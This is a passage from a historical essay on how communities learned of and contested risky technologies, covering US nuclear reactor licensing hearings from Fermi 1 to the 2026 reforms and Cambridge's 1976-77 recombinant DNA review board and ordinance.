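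Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo then asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were partly political, since organised labour wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop nuclear power, and 1956 was an election year. Mazuzan and Walker note that Anderson and his allies had encouraged the unions. But Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, also argued that people living near the reactor deserved to hear the facts before it started operating.

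The AEC granted a hearing and released the advisers' letter in October, but let construction continue. Its rules would have allowed it to announce its intention to issue the permit and give objectors 15 days to ask for a hearing, but it had chosen to issue the permit first and hear complaints afterwards. In December an AEC official warned the agency's consultants that testifying could break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert ever testified voluntarily for the unions. The unions also asked for 73 classified papers, and after a review, the AEC declassified 58 of them in whole or in part.

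The AEC upheld its own permit in 1959, and the unions went to court. A federal appeals court ruled for them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make its final safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this "a light-hearted approach" to an exceptionally dangerous process. The main disagreement was over whether officials could refuse a licence to a finished reactor. The unions thought the money already spent would obviously sway officials, but the majority would not presume this.

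Fermi 1 started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the plates late in the design to protect the vessel if fuel ever melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The containment had worked, as the AEC's staff had expected, but the cause was the kind of trivial detail Brooks had warned about. A public hearing would probably not have found the loose plate, but a prototype in the desert might have, far from Detroit. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

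### What Congress required in 1957

Congress acted before the courts did. Anderson wanted the AEC to "do its business out of doors", and in March 1957 he introduced a bill to make it do so. The AEC disliked compulsory hearings. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) says the AEC muted its objections because Congress had tied the hearings to government insurance for reactor accidents, which the AEC wanted. The combined law passed that September.

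The law made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and required publication of its reports except for classified parts. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application after at least 30 days' notice, even if nobody objected. People living nearby therefore got advance notice, the experts' opinion and a forum, but not a veto. A person whose interests a reactor might affect could ask to become a party to the case, call witnesses and appeal to the courts, but the AEC made the decision. The insurance half of the law, known as the Price-Anderson Act, capped the damages that victims of an accident could collect from the industry.

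The committee's staff predicted that year that a hearing without opponents could be over in about a day and would not be much of a burden to anyone. But William Mitchell, the AEC's chief lawyer, warned that a legal requirement to hold hearings would be hard to repeal even if it stopped being useful. By the early 1960s the AEC was holding hearings at both stages of licensing and for significant amendments, usually with only its own staff and the applicant taking part. In 1962 Congress limited the requirement to the construction permit.

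### Ravenswood and Bodega Bay

Neighbours soon found that they could stop a reactor without winning a hearing if they learned of it early enough. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, applied to build a very large reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. Residents organised against it, and the city council considered a ban. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told Congress that he would not dream of living in Queens if the company built it. The AEC's own experts had doubts about such a crowded site. Consolidated Edison withdrew in January 1964, before any hearing.

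The company said it had found cheaper hydroelectric power in Canada. That may have been part of the reason, so Ravenswood does not prove that protest alone can stop a reactor. But the application was public for a year before anyone could build, which gave residents, politicians and a famous dissenter time to make it harder for the company to go ahead.

At Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, regulators learned more about a proposed reactor site because of public attention. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build on a headland close to the San Andreas fault, which had caused the 1906 earthquake. Many of the first opponents cared mostly about the scenery and the fishing, but the opposition later focused on earthquakes. On Memorial Day in 1963, opponents released hundreds of balloons to show where the wind might carry radioactive material. A geologist who examined the site for them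 warned of the earthquake danger, and government geologists then found a fault running through the pit the company had dug for the reactor.

In October 1964 the AEC's advisory committee concluded that the plant could be built safely, but the AEC's staff judged the site unsuitable. The company withdrew within days, though residents had not voted on the reactor and no judge had blocked it. The opponents had time, access to the plans and a specific question that the company could not answer.

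### The study that stayed in a drawer

A published safety review is of limited use if officials withhold their estimate of what an accident could do. The AEC published such an estimate in 1957, as part of the debate over insurance. It estimated that a severe accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a city could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but considered such an accident extremely unlikely.

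In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the study for the much larger reactors that companies now wanted to build. The new estimates were worse, and working papers gave a figure of 45,000 deaths and compared the area of a possible disaster to the state of Pennsylvania. These worst-case calculations assumed that the safety systems and the containment both failed, and the scientists had no good way to estimate how likely that was. AEC officials feared that the public would remember the number of deaths without considering how likely such an accident was. In 1965 the agency told Congress in general terms that the damage might be substantially greater than the earlier estimate, but it did not publish the updated study. It released the papers only in 1973, when critics were threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

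The officials were probably right that people would misread the numbers. But communities were deciding during those eight years whether to welcome or fight new reactors, and the only official estimate they could read was one the AEC knew was out of date. Distrust of the AEC's two roles kept growing, and Congress passed a law in 1974 to abolish the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

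### Fifteen minutes' notice

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that the hearings had done little to prepare anyone for an emergency. One of the plant's reactors began to overheat at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the operators alerted the state around three hours later. Two days after that, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left, many from places the advice did not cover. County officials had planned for a five-mile evacuation and had to improvise one for 20 miles.

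In 1980 the NRC set up two *emergency planning zones* around each power reactor. In the inner zone, about 10 miles in radius, officials must be ready to shelter or evacuate people. In the outer zone, about 50 miles in radius, they must be ready to control contaminated food, milk and water. Operators must notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and the warning system must be able to alert essentially everyone in the inner zone within about 15 minutes of officials deciding to use it. Residents also receive information each year about what to do in an emergency.

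The planning rules also gave local governments some unexpected power. The NRC would not license a plant without a workable emergency plan, including a way to warn the public. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, and it refused to take part in planning. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that a utility could offer its own plan instead, and it eventually licensed Shoreham, but by then the owner had agreed to close it. This was about as close as a US community has come to vetoing a finished reactor. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never sold electricity commercially.

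Since 2023, the NRC has allowed emergency planning zones for small modern reactors to be sized to the calculated hazard, so a zone might end at the plant's fence. This is sensible if the calculations are right, but people living near one of these reactors may have no sirens or evacuation plan.

### Whether the mandatory hearing is worth keeping

The mandatory hearing that Congress created in 1957 survived all of this, but it changed greatly. It takes place whether or not anyone objects, though people often confuse it with a *contested hearing*, which takes place only when someone does. To get a contested hearing, an objector must apply in time, usually within 60 days, show a personal stake, typically by living within 50 miles of the reactor, and raise a specific problem that meets the NRC's criteria. For decades the NRC held the mandatory hearing at the end of its review to check that its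 staff had done their work properly, and members of the public could watch but not take part.

The hearing for two proposed reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, in December 2017, lasted about four and a half hours. Bowen and colleagues found that technical staff spent 5,591 hours on it, not counting lawyers, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million, and they assume the applicant spent a similar amount. The NRC had already held about 80 public meetings and teleconferences on the project and spent 89,000 hours reviewing it. The project was the fifth to use its reactor design. Bowen and colleagues cite an Idaho National Laboratory study which found that such hearings delayed licences by four to seven months.

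They want Congress to abolish the requirement because, they argue, the internet, open-records laws and public environmental reviews now do what Anderson wanted. One of them, Stephen Burns, was among the commissioners who asked questions at the Turkey Point hearing. The industry agrees. Jeremy Harrell, who runs the advocacy group ClearPath Action, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that a hearing takes about 1,500 staff hours and delays approval by six months on average, according to Nuclear News' *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation* (2026). His lower figure may reflect the NRC's recent switch to written hearings.

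Environmental and scientific groups have defended the hearing. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Senate in 2016 that it fills a gap when nobody can mount a contested case, because many communities cannot afford the lawyers and experts required. The Natural Resources Defense Council pointed to hearings that had exposed weak staff work. At Clinton, Illinois, a licensing board complained that the staff's review of a site gave too little information to judge the staff's conclusions. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the commissioners required tougher checks on certain safety valves before the owner could load fuel.

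The examples are real but modest. The Clinton board still recommended approval. The advisory committee had already raised the valve problem in a public report, and the commissioners could have imposed their condition without a hearing. Bowen and colleagues conclude that none of the cases their opponents cite changed the outcome of a licence. But staff may prepare more carefully when they expect the commissioners to question them in public, and a count of changed outcomes would miss that benefit. Nobody seems to have measured it. On the evidence so far, the old hearing was easier to defend for a new design than for a fifth copy of the same reactor, where it was an expensive check.

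### What has changed since 2023

Federal law still requires the hearing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for some licensing hearings but kept the requirement. In November 2026 the House passed the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, which would end hearings that nobody has requested and keep contested ones, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

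The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), which took effect on 8 June, moved the hearing to near the start of a review and put a staff facilitator in charge of it instead of the commissioners. The agency reasoned that it could choose the format because the 1957 law requires a hearing but does not specify its form. It adopted the policy without asking for public comment.

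| | Mandatory hearing, old practice | Mandatory hearing since June 2026 | Contested hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | After the staff's review | About 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application | After the NRC admits an objection |
| Who takes part | Applicant and NRC staff | Applicant, NRC staff and the public | Applicant, NRC staff and objectors |
| What it can do | Find the review inadequate | Collect questions and comments | Rule on the objection |

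The NRC argues that people can now speak while their comments can still affect the review. That answers an old complaint that officials ask for the public's views after they have settled everything. But residents must now comment before the safety evaluation exists. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the independent check has gone and that the new hearing produces no findings and binds nobody. It is right that the new hearing produces no findings and binds nobody, but residents lost little by this because they had no part in the old hearing. The loss of the independent check matters more, because the commissioners no longer have to examine the finished review in public.

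An early hearing of the new kind took place in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2026, for a reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build on the Clinch River. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission scheduled a short presentation on its safety evaluation, followed by a long session of questions. That evaluation existed only because the review was nearly over when the policy changed. People at later hearings will usually have only the company's application to read beforehand.

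Contested hearings used to take years. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after the NRC admits an objection, while its staff are still reviewing the application. This spares applicants a long wait, but objectors may have to argue before seeing the staff's final conclusions.

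The House also voted to loosen the other half of the 1957 bargain, review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Another of its November bills would let the committee decline to review matters it considers routine, and would direct it towards new and safety-significant questions. Democrats had objected in July to limiting independent reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). A reactor as unusual as Fermi 1 would presumably still get a full review, but the committee would write fewer opinions overall, leaving fewer for the public to read.

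### Reactors outside the licensing system

A group of new test reactors does not go through these hearings. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to authorise at least three advanced reactors, aiming for each to reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects that August. It authorises them itself, without an NRC licence, so the 1957 hearing requirement does not apply and neighbours have no right to a contested hearing before the NRC. The department both promotes nuclear power and decides whether these reactors are safe. Congress broke up the AEC largely to separate those two roles.

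In February 2026 the department also excluded advanced reactors from the environmental review that normally lets the public comment on a large project before officials approve it. It reasoned that these designs have safety features, fuel types and limited amounts of radioactive material that keep the consequences of an accident small. Officials must still check each project for unusual circumstances before applying the exclusion. Opponents reply that the department is relying on the expected behaviour of machines that nobody has run for long. Both points have some merit. A small reactor holds far less radioactive material than a large power plant, but fuel in Fermi 1 melted for a reason that nobody had included in their calculations.

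Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality, at Idaho National Laboratory in early June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*, 2026). Valar Atomics followed later that month with a reactor it had flown to Utah. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that a third, built by Deployable Energy, had met the president's goal, and Aalo Atomics soon added a fourth. The Antares, Valar and Aalo tests ran at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Such tests create very little of the radioactive waste that makes an accident dangerous, so they put neighbours at much less risk than full-power operation would.

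Most of the criticism concerns what the public could find out. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security rules for the programme and shared them with the companies but not with the public. Nuclear News reported that Rep. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, complained at the June hearing that the energy secretary had provided little information on how the fast track would preserve safety and transparency. The NRC has also proposed a quicker licensing route for designs that the department has already approved, so decisions made in the pilot programme could carry over to commercial plants.

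In Parsons, Kansas, Deep Fission wants to lower a small reactor down a borehole about a mile deep. The company argues that the surrounding rock would contain any release. Critics object that residents have not had the public meetings that an NRC application would normally bring. Deep Fission held its groundbreaking in December 2025, about eight months before World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reported that the department had approved the reactor's safety design.

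Castor's remedy is the Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act, which the House passed along with the hearings bill. It would require the department to post each reactor authorisation and each change to its safety standards on a public website within 24 hours. Residents of a town like Parsons would then learn of an approval within a day, but would still have no right to comment beforehand.

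## Cambridge and the recombinant DNA vote, 1974 to 1977

In the 1970s, a university could put new genes into bacteria without the federal permit and public hearing that a company needed to build a power reactor. When Harvard planned a laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the city council held its own hearings, stopped the riskier experiments for seven months and asked a board of residents to study the danger. The council then made the board's advice law.

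### Moving genes between species

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called *plasmids*. Biologists remove plasmids, cut them open with an enzyme and mix them with similarly cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologists put these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the new piece usually adds less than a thousandth to the cell's DNA, so the result is not half bacterium and half frog. Talbot was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research.

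The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. A laboratory worker might swallow some *E. coli* carrying a gene for a poison, or genes from a virus that causes tumours. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explained that the laboratory strain, K-12, does not normally settle in the gut but stays alive as it passes through. It might pass the plasmid to the worker's own gut bacteria, which do settle there, and the worker could then spread those bacteria to other people.

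The National Institutes of Health (NIH) thought this unlikely, because a bacterium carrying useless genes tends to lose out to its relatives. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), an NIH draft environmental review, gives an example in which an altered strain makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival. Its share falls to one in a million in about 200 generations, or eight to nine days if the bacteria divide every hour. The calculation fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, for instance by making it resistant to an antibiotic that its human host is taking. Nobody had seen a recombinant organism do any harm, but experience with them was limited.

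### The scientists' pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the project at a workshop on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack thought it would be "a real disaster" if a virus scientists were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg gave up the experiment.

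Three years later, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Its letter, published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974, also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. The pause was voluntary, and nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored it.

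The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing recombinant research or considering it, experts on its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairmen. They did not ask government agencies to send official representatives and set aside no places for laboratory technicians or for the towns where the work would happen. The NIH's account mentions four lawyers. Journalists covered the meeting widely, but the organisers wanted the Academy to forbid anyone to copy or distribute the tapes.

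In a show of hands, a large majority of participants agreed that most of the research could resume if each experiment's containment matched its possible hazard. They judged some experiments too dangerous to attempt yet.

The biologists had therefore told the public about a hazard before anyone was hurt, which neither Compton in Chicago nor the managers at Hanford had done. But they had not asked the public what to do about it, and their openness had drawbacks. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director during the controversy, later wrote that the scientists had risked their freedom from outside control by restricting themselves. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign that the danger was real.

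### The federal guidelines of 1976

The NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar. All its members were scientists until 1976, when it added a professor of government and a bioethicist. Most of the letters it received about an early draft of the guidelines called them too lax. The NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 and issued the final guidelines on 23 June. They set four levels of physical containment, each adding to the requirements of the one below.

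| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Restricted entry, and air pressure that draws air into the laboratory instead of letting it drift out |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers and treatment of air and waste, with all work done through gloves in airtight cabinets |

The guidelines also required *biological containment*, the use of organisms too weak to live outside the laboratory. K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as EK1, the lowest level. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or its plasmid further, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile, and show in laboratory tests that the foreign genes would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals or people. Every permitted *E. coli* experiment had both a P level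 and an EK level. The NIH banned a few kinds of work, such as transferring the gene for botulism toxin, and for the time being also banned releasing recombinant organisms outdoors.

These rules applied only to NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies could legally ignore them.

The NIH issued the guidelines before it finished the environmental review that federal law normally required first. It argued that months without rules would make an escape more likely. That was a sensible reason, but issuing the guidelines early meant the public could comment on the full review only after the decision. The NIH also conceded that its confidence in the guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little data.

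### How Harvard's plan became public

The University of Michigan had faced a similar dispute that spring. After a faculty member, Susan Wright, questioned plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory, the university held a two-day public forum that drew more than 600 people. The university kept the decision for itself, and two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously.

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. According to Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), a Harvard committee called a low-key "public" meeting about the plan, and city councillor Barbara Ackermann attended. At about the same time, a local alternative newspaper made the laboratory its lead story. Ackermann took the news to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. According to *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), an episode of the Science History Institute's podcast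 Distillations, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a microbe that escapes containment, the night before the meeting.

The city therefore learned of the laboratory about a year before it was due to open, but only because a councillor and a newspaper took an interest. At the hearing Vellucci asked whether anyone from Harvard had ever bothered to write to him or the council about the experiments.

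Vellucci had grown up in working-class Cambridge and had feuded with Harvard for years. He had relatives who worked at the university, some washing laboratory glassware, so he knew that people other than scientists worked in its laboratories. He was also good at attracting attention, and in a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, he warned that a tiny microorganism could be "just as destructive as a full scale monster".

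### The hearings of June and July

The first hearing, on 23 June 1976, began with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". Protesters held up a banner reading "No recombination without representation". Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) preserves the scene. He asked whether he had *E. coli* inside him at that moment, and whether the scientists could guarantee that there was no risk at all.

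No scientist could guarantee that. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard molecular biologist whose work was at stake, replied that no recombinant experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked him what the hell he would do if one did. Ptashne said that this was extremely unlikely and compared the risk to crossing a street. Clem told him that he had not answered the question, which was about preparing for an accident rather than how likely one was. Ptashne could have pointed to the emergency plans that the new federal guidelines required.

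Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, brought those guidelines to the hearing on the day the NIH issued them. She had been one of the more cautious scientists at Asilomar, and told the council she was surprised to be counted among the unconcerned. Between the two hearings, Berg (1976) wrote to the council that few scientists anywhere denied that the research would revolutionise biology and bring wide benefits.

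The best-known scientist to testify against the laboratory was Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also in Cambridge. He told the council that people in his own laboratories got sick and that workers there poured salmonella down the drain without decontaminating it. He compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. He thought the choice of equipment was a scientific question, but that the people who paid for the research and bore its risks should decide whether it went ahead. Other critics included the Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and her husband, George Wald, a Nobel laureate.

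Clem had realised early on that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had arrived at their safety rules. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military, and argued that people with a stake in an activity should not also regulate it. Critics had made the same objection to the Atomic Energy Commission's double role. A non-scientist can assess a conflict of interest, and this one was real, since many of the people who wrote the guidelines did recombinant research themselves.

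At the end of the second hearing, on 7 July, Vellucci proposed to ban all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop almost every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. The council instead voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, and decided to create a review board.

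Science for the People, a group of radical scientists and activists, welcomed the vote in *Current Opinion* (1976) but complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. It also objected that work at the lower P levels continued. The second objection had merit, because the P levels were based on the scientists' estimates of danger, and an experiment wrongly classed as safe would have had fewer barriers around it.

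### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council left the choice of members to James Sullivan, the city manager. He chose Cambridge residents "from different walks of life" who had no part in the research. Some people had advised him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In his 6 August letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected this plan because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, which others wanted, because scientists were already arguing over the hazard and he would have trouble finding any without fixed opinions.

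Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan's letter lists nine. Francis Comunale, the city's acting health commissioner, was to be chairman, but he gave up his vote because the board had to report to him, a possible conflict of interest. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took over as chairman. That left eight voting members, four men and four women. Talbot and some anniversary articles give the figure as seven, which does not match the city's list.

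The other voting members were a hospital nun, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a community worker, a public health nurse, a doctor and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did biological research, though the doctor, John Brusch, specialised in infectious diseases.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could request laboratory plans, call on officials and, with his approval, hire consultants. He also wanted Harvard and MIT to let the health commissioner attend meetings of their internal biohazard committees and to send the city notices and minutes of every meeting. This would keep the city informed about the universities' work without giving it power to stop an experiment.

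The board met regularly for more than four months, sometimes in public and sometimes in private. It heard about 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. It worked somewhat like a jury, and one member compared the end of the process to jurors wearing one another out until they agreed. Meanwhile, the council unanimously extended the moratorium for another three months, partly because it wanted to see an environmental impact statement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

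The board finished its report on 21 December and presented it to the council on 5 January 1977. It recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with several extra precautions. It also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could look for diseases that take years to appear. Krimsky wrote afterwards that scientists had often relied on analogy and evolutionary theory, with little data, to argue that the work was safe.

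The board came close to demanding consent in one passage of its report, where it wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". It did not propose asking each resident. In practice, the board advised nine elected councillors, who made the decision and could refuse.

Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported that scientists on both sides praised the board. Wald, who still opposed the research, thought it had educated itself very successfully. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the board wanted every P3 experiment to use bacteria weakened to at least EK2, a combination he thought would be safe enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra safeguard was little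 burden to researchers.

### What the ordinance added

Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days, but the council approved only 30. On 7 February 1977 he proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, and filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes Ackermann's argument that a ban would not work because scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

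The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) adopted the NIH guidelines, including future amendments, and went beyond them in several ways.

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH money | Everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
| P3 experiments | Biological containment depended on the experiment | At least EK2 in every case |
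| More hazardous experiments | Some allowed in P4 laboratories | None allowed |
| Outside review | NIH | A new city committee, which could also visit laboratories |
| Penalty | Funding at risk | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

Laboratories also had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and write a safety manual for the city to review. Institutions had to investigate any unusual illness in a worker and report it to the health commissioner. This was an early example of incident reporting, although the reports went to an official rather than to the neighbours.

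The moratorium had delayed P3 work at MIT by about six weeks and had not delayed it at Harvard. MIT's P3 laboratories had been ready since late December, The Harvard Crimson reported, but Harvard's would not be finished until June. The councillors argued more about who should pay for the new city committee, which Vellucci expected to cost between $11,000 and $24,000 a year. He wanted the universities to pay. Another councillor, Francis Duehay, objected that regulators should not depend on money from the institutions they regulate.

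The ordinance also changed the membership of each university's own safety panel. The NIH guidelines already required such a panel, and most universities had one for other hazards. Cambridge required each panel to include a representative of the technicians and at least one community member from outside the institution, whom a city health board had to approve. In December 1978 the NIH adopted a similar national rule. Every *institutional biosafety committee*, as these panels are now called, had to have at least two members who represented the surrounding community and had no connection to the institution, but the federal rule gave the city no say in choosing them.

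### Other towns, and Congress

Talbot lists several places that had followed Cambridge by 1983 in making the NIH guidelines mandatory: Princeton in New Jersey, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, and the states of New York and Maryland. The City of Waltham (1981) copied some of Cambridge's wording almost exactly, but protected work already in progress from later changes to the city's health regulations.

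Congress came close to passing a national law. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and a committee of federal agencies recommended extending the guidelines to industry. At a hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy asked Fredrickson whether private companies were following the guidelines. Fredrickson thought they probably took equally strict precautions but admitted he did not know.

None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and the evidence about the risks was becoming more reassuring. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977. From 1980 companies could register their experiments with the NIH voluntarily, but outside places like Cambridge no law required them to follow the NIH's rules or to tell anyone what they were doing.

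### A hazard that proved small

The simplest criticism of Cambridge is that the danger was never serious. In June 1977, four months after the vote, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Government scientists also ran some of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory, with reassuring results. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot knew of no demonstrated harm. The NIH relaxed its rules so much that Harvard never needed the P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA, and the space became offices.

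This record shows that the fears were exaggerated, at least for the experiments that most laboratories were doing. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous work, which the early guidelines had banned or restricted to P4 laboratories. The council also could not have known about evidence that arrived after its vote. Finding out more was worth a six-week delay at MIT, but a permanent ban would have been much harder to defend. Park and Thacher wrote that an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 research nearly passed, but the six-to-five vote they give is impossible for a council of nine.

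### Whether residents can judge a technical risk

Many people have treated the review board as proof that ordinary citizens can decide a scientific question. Krimsky thought so, and Park and Thacher concluded that non-experts had shown they could judge experts. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, had expected "brush fires" if communities got involved in decisions about biohazards. The praise from both Wald and Meselson is good evidence against his prediction.

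The board's task was easier than it looks because it could start from federal rules that scientists had spent more than a year writing. Hayes said its additional precautions came from reports by other groups. The EK2 requirement, for example, came from the University of Michigan. Cambridge also had eminent scientists on both sides who were willing to testify, while the unions that fought the Fermi 1 reactor could not get a single atomic expert to volunteer. Park and Thacher doubted that other cities could count on a manager who would choose such an independent board. Because the hazard turned out to be small, nobody knows whether the board's eight members would have recognised a large one. They did show that residents with enough time, and access to experts who disagree, can question a safety case and reach a decision that both sides respect.

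### Rules that companies could plan around

Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened its first American facility in Cambridge in 1983, according to Cambridge Day. Vellucci cut the ribbon and said that he liked recombinant DNA experiments "particularly when they pay taxes". By then the city had added permits and inspections for companies. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, still requires all such work to follow the NIH guidelines. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits.

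In June 2026, for the fiftieth anniversary, actors performed the hearings as a play in the same council chamber. Several people involved told GBH News that the fight had helped create the industry. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who watched the hearings and later co-founded Biogen, said that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty". Clem, who later built laboratories for the industry as a property developer, gave the same explanation. King still wishes the rules had been stronger but considers them a step forward for public health.

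Companies elsewhere had reason to worry about local opposition, whereas a company in Cambridge at least knew which committee it had to satisfy. The Harvard Crimson reported that in April 1981, after a hospital decided to lease space to a gene-splicing company, residents of Boston's Mission Hill denounced researchers at a hearing as "puppets of the profit motive."

How much this mattered is hard to establish. Sharp and Clem were recalling events from decades earlier, and both had benefited from the industry. Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, and Sharp already worked at MIT. Genentech, the industry's first great success, grew in California without Cambridge's ordinance. The evidence does show that a local veto, followed by clear rules, did not drive the industry away, though many scientists had feared in 1976 that it would.

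## Field releases and right-to-know laws, 1983 to 2001

The federal guidelines that Cambridge wrote into law in 1977 prohibited releasing recombinant organisms outdoors. In 1978 the NIH let its director make exceptions, and in June 1983 the director approved a plan to put engineered bacteria on crops in northern California. Containment could not protect the neighbours, because the experiment required releasing the bacteria. Whether neighbours heard about such tests in advance depended largely on the developer. During the same years, accidents at Seveso, Bhopal and Chernobyl led governments to require some kinds of notice by law.

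### The ice-minus lawsuit
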